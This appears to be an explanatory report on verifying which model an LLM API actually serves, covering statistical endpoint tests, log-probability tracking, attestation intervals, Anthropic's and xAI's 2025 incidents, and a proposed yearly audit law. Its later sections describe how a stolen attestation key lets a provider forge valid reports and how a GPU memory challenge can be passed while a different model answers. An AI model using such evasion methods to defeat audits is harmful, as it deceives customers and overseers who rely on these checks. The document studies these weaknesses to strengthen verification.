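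In one test, 11 of 31 endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for one or two of these. The test can also miss differences. Its median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of deliberate alterations, such as compressed weights, with about ten samples per prompt.

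Around a third of these endpoints were probably not serving exactly the named model. This doesn't show that a third of the companies were cheating, because compression, a watermark or different software can also make an endpoint fail the test, and some of the altered models may have answered just as well. The figure also doesn't measure how often models change. An endpoint that served a compressed model from its first day would fail the test but still pass every attestation against its own start-up hash.

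Measuring how often a deployed service changes requires repeating a test on a schedule, which gets expensive if each round needs many long answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method for APIs that return the log probabilities of candidate next tokens along with the text. The method requests a single token, records these log probabilities, and repeats the request often enough to average out small variations between runs. A shift in the average indicates that something has changed. In the paper's tests, the method detected one additional step of training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

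At that price, a hospital could test hourly, but it would learn only that the model had changed, not which model was now running or whether the change mattered. The test doesn't work with providers that don't return log probabilities. A provider could also recognise a one-token test request and send it to the audited model, just as it could with a request for an attestation.

Planned changes are easier to track in services that attest. Apple, for example, has committed to logging every production release, so anyone can count them. The log doesn't cover accidental changes, which have so far become public mainly because a company explained what had gone wrong.

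### Three bugs at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. None involved a deliberate change to the model's weights.

The first began on 5 August, when the company's system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

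The other two began on 25 August. A faulty configuration on some servers occasionally caused the model to choose tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Separately, new code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, so the server sometimes discarded the most probable token.

A hash of the weights file would not have shown any of this. A measurement that included the serving software and its settings would have shown the faulty configuration and the new code. The routing error is harder to detect, because each server may have been running what its attestation described. To detect it, the hospital would have needed evidence from the server that answered, including its context-window setting, and a rule about which setting to expect.

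Even then, every attestation might have passed, because Anthropic made these changes on purpose and would presumably have added the new hashes to its list of approved releases, as with any update. The hashes would still have given customers a dated list of changes to compare with their complaints. That could have been useful, since Anthropic's own evaluations failed to capture the problems users were reporting.

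The attestation interval would hardly have mattered, because the bugs lasted between one week and one month. A daily check would have detected the altered software as reliably as one every two seconds. Timing would have mattered more for sampling answers. In the worst hour, a random sample of 29 Sonnet 4 answers would have had a 99% chance of including at least one from the wrong servers. In the first weeks, when 0.8% of requests were affected, the chance would have been 21%.

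### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. The company corrected the prompt the same day and started publishing its system prompts on GitHub.

Here too the weights stayed the same. A commitment to the system prompt, as in *Trusted Model Environment*, would have revealed the change if the server had included the prompt's hash in its evidence. Publishing the prompt, as xAI does, is a weaker remedy because without an attestation nobody outside the company can confirm that the bot uses the published text.

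The interval between checks matters more when a change lasts only hours. By the ratio *d*/*T* given earlier, a daily check has a one-in-three chance of catching an eight-hour change, while an hourly check is certain to catch it.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the request reached the model. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. An attestation of the model server alone would have shown the correct weights for the whole period. To detect the update, the verifier would have needed a measurement of the program that assembled the prompt, or of the final prompt.

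| Change | Hash of the weights | Hash of serving software and settings | Commitment to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers (Anthropic) | No | Only with evidence from the server that answered | No |
| Faulty server configuration (Anthropic) | No | Yes | No |
| New token-selection code (Anthropic) | No | Yes | No |
| Altered system prompt (xAI, May) | No | Only if the settings include the prompt | Yes |
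| Changed code ahead of the model (xAI, July) | No | Only if it includes that code | Only if it covers the final prompt |

These incidents are a poor basis for estimating *r*, because they became public only after the results were bad enough for users to notice. Companies with quieter or undisclosed problems don't appear. Roughly, three bugs that start within a month correspond to one change every ten days. That is three times the rate in the earlier example, where the best interval was 12 minutes, and it would shorten the interval to about seven. The table matters more than this correction, because a provider that attested its weights every seven minutes would still have missed all five changes.

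### After someone steals the attestation key

The discussion so far has assumed that attestations are genuine, even when they cover too little. Several attacks published in the autumn of 2025 undermine this assumption. They include TEE.fail (described earlier) and WireTap, which both recovered attestation keys, and Battering RAM. All three require physical access to the connection between processor and memory.

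Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That position is defensible for the usual customer, who rents a server from a large cloud company and worries about other tenants or a curious administrator. Locked cages and cameras address much of the remaining risk. The position is less reassuring for the hospital, because a model provider that hosts its own servers has physical access to them. Gloria Z considers extracting keys this way relatively easy for the parties to an international treaty, who would control their own data centres and have far more at stake.

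Anyone with the stolen key can produce a valid report for any measurement, without the original chip. Suppose the provider runs the cheaper model on an ordinary server. When the hospital sends a nonce, the provider writes a report containing the nonce and the audited model's hash, then signs it with the stolen key. The signature is valid, the nonce is new and the hash matches.

If the hospital asks for attestations more often, the provider just forges more of them, going from one an hour to 1,800 an hour if the interval is two seconds. If the hospital wants the hash of each answer in the evidence, the provider adds that too. Every check passes even when the wrong model is running, so the chance of detection is zero at any interval, and random timing doesn't help. The formulas for catching a change don't apply here because they assume that a check on the wrong model fails.

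The interval matters again if the manufacturer discovers the theft and revokes the key. A verifier that requests an attestation every hour and fetches the latest revocation list each time will reject the forger within the hour. The older answers are a bigger problem because nobody may know when the theft took place, in which case the hospital would have to doubt every answer that relied on the key since the provider first had the machine.

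Several defences make one stolen key less useful. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the Data Center Execution Assurance protocol, which combines evidence from the chip manufacturer with evidence from the data centre's operator. A forger would then also have to make the report appear to come from a trusted building. The paper adds that Intel has announced its own scheme against physical attacks, Platform Ownership Endorsement. A second signature from the operator helps the hospital only if the operator is independent of the provider, because a provider that runs the building can supply both signatures.

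On Google's cloud, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. It also keeps an append-only list of all the hardware in the service. The list should stop a forger who extracts a key from a processor bought elsewhere, but not one who extracts a key from a listed machine.

Apple also planned for physical attacks from the start, unlike the processor makers. According to its launch description, Apple photographs the components of its servers at high resolution before sealing them, checks the machines again when they arrive at the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. Apple assumes that a well-equipped attacker may still get into a few servers, and it tries to prevent the attacker from using them to target a particular person. Each phone encrypts its request so that only a few servers can read it, and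 the request doesn't identify the user to the load balancer. These measures protect privacy, but they wouldn't help a hospital whose provider had compromised all of the provider's own servers.

Checks that don't rely on the attestation key still work if the key is stolen. One is to recompute a sample of answers. Another, described by Gloria Z, is a memory residency challenge, in which the auditor asks a GPU for a quick calculation that uses the audited weights, with a deadline too short for the GPU to load them if they aren't already in its memory. Passing shows that the weights were in memory, but it doesn't show that they produced the doctor's answer. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 has 80 GB, so a provider could keep the audited model loaded for the challenges and answer the doctor with a smaller model on the same GPU.

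### A yearly audit in law

Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, so the law sets a minimum frequency instead of leaving it to the developer. A service that produces 50 answers a second would produce almost 1.6 billion between audits. If the auditor tested the running system on a single random day, the test would have about an 8% chance of falling during a month-long fault such as Anthropic's routing error, and a 0.3% chance of falling during a one-day fault. An auditor can also look back over the year, but the result would then depend on what the developer had recorded and whether it could have altered those records before the audit.
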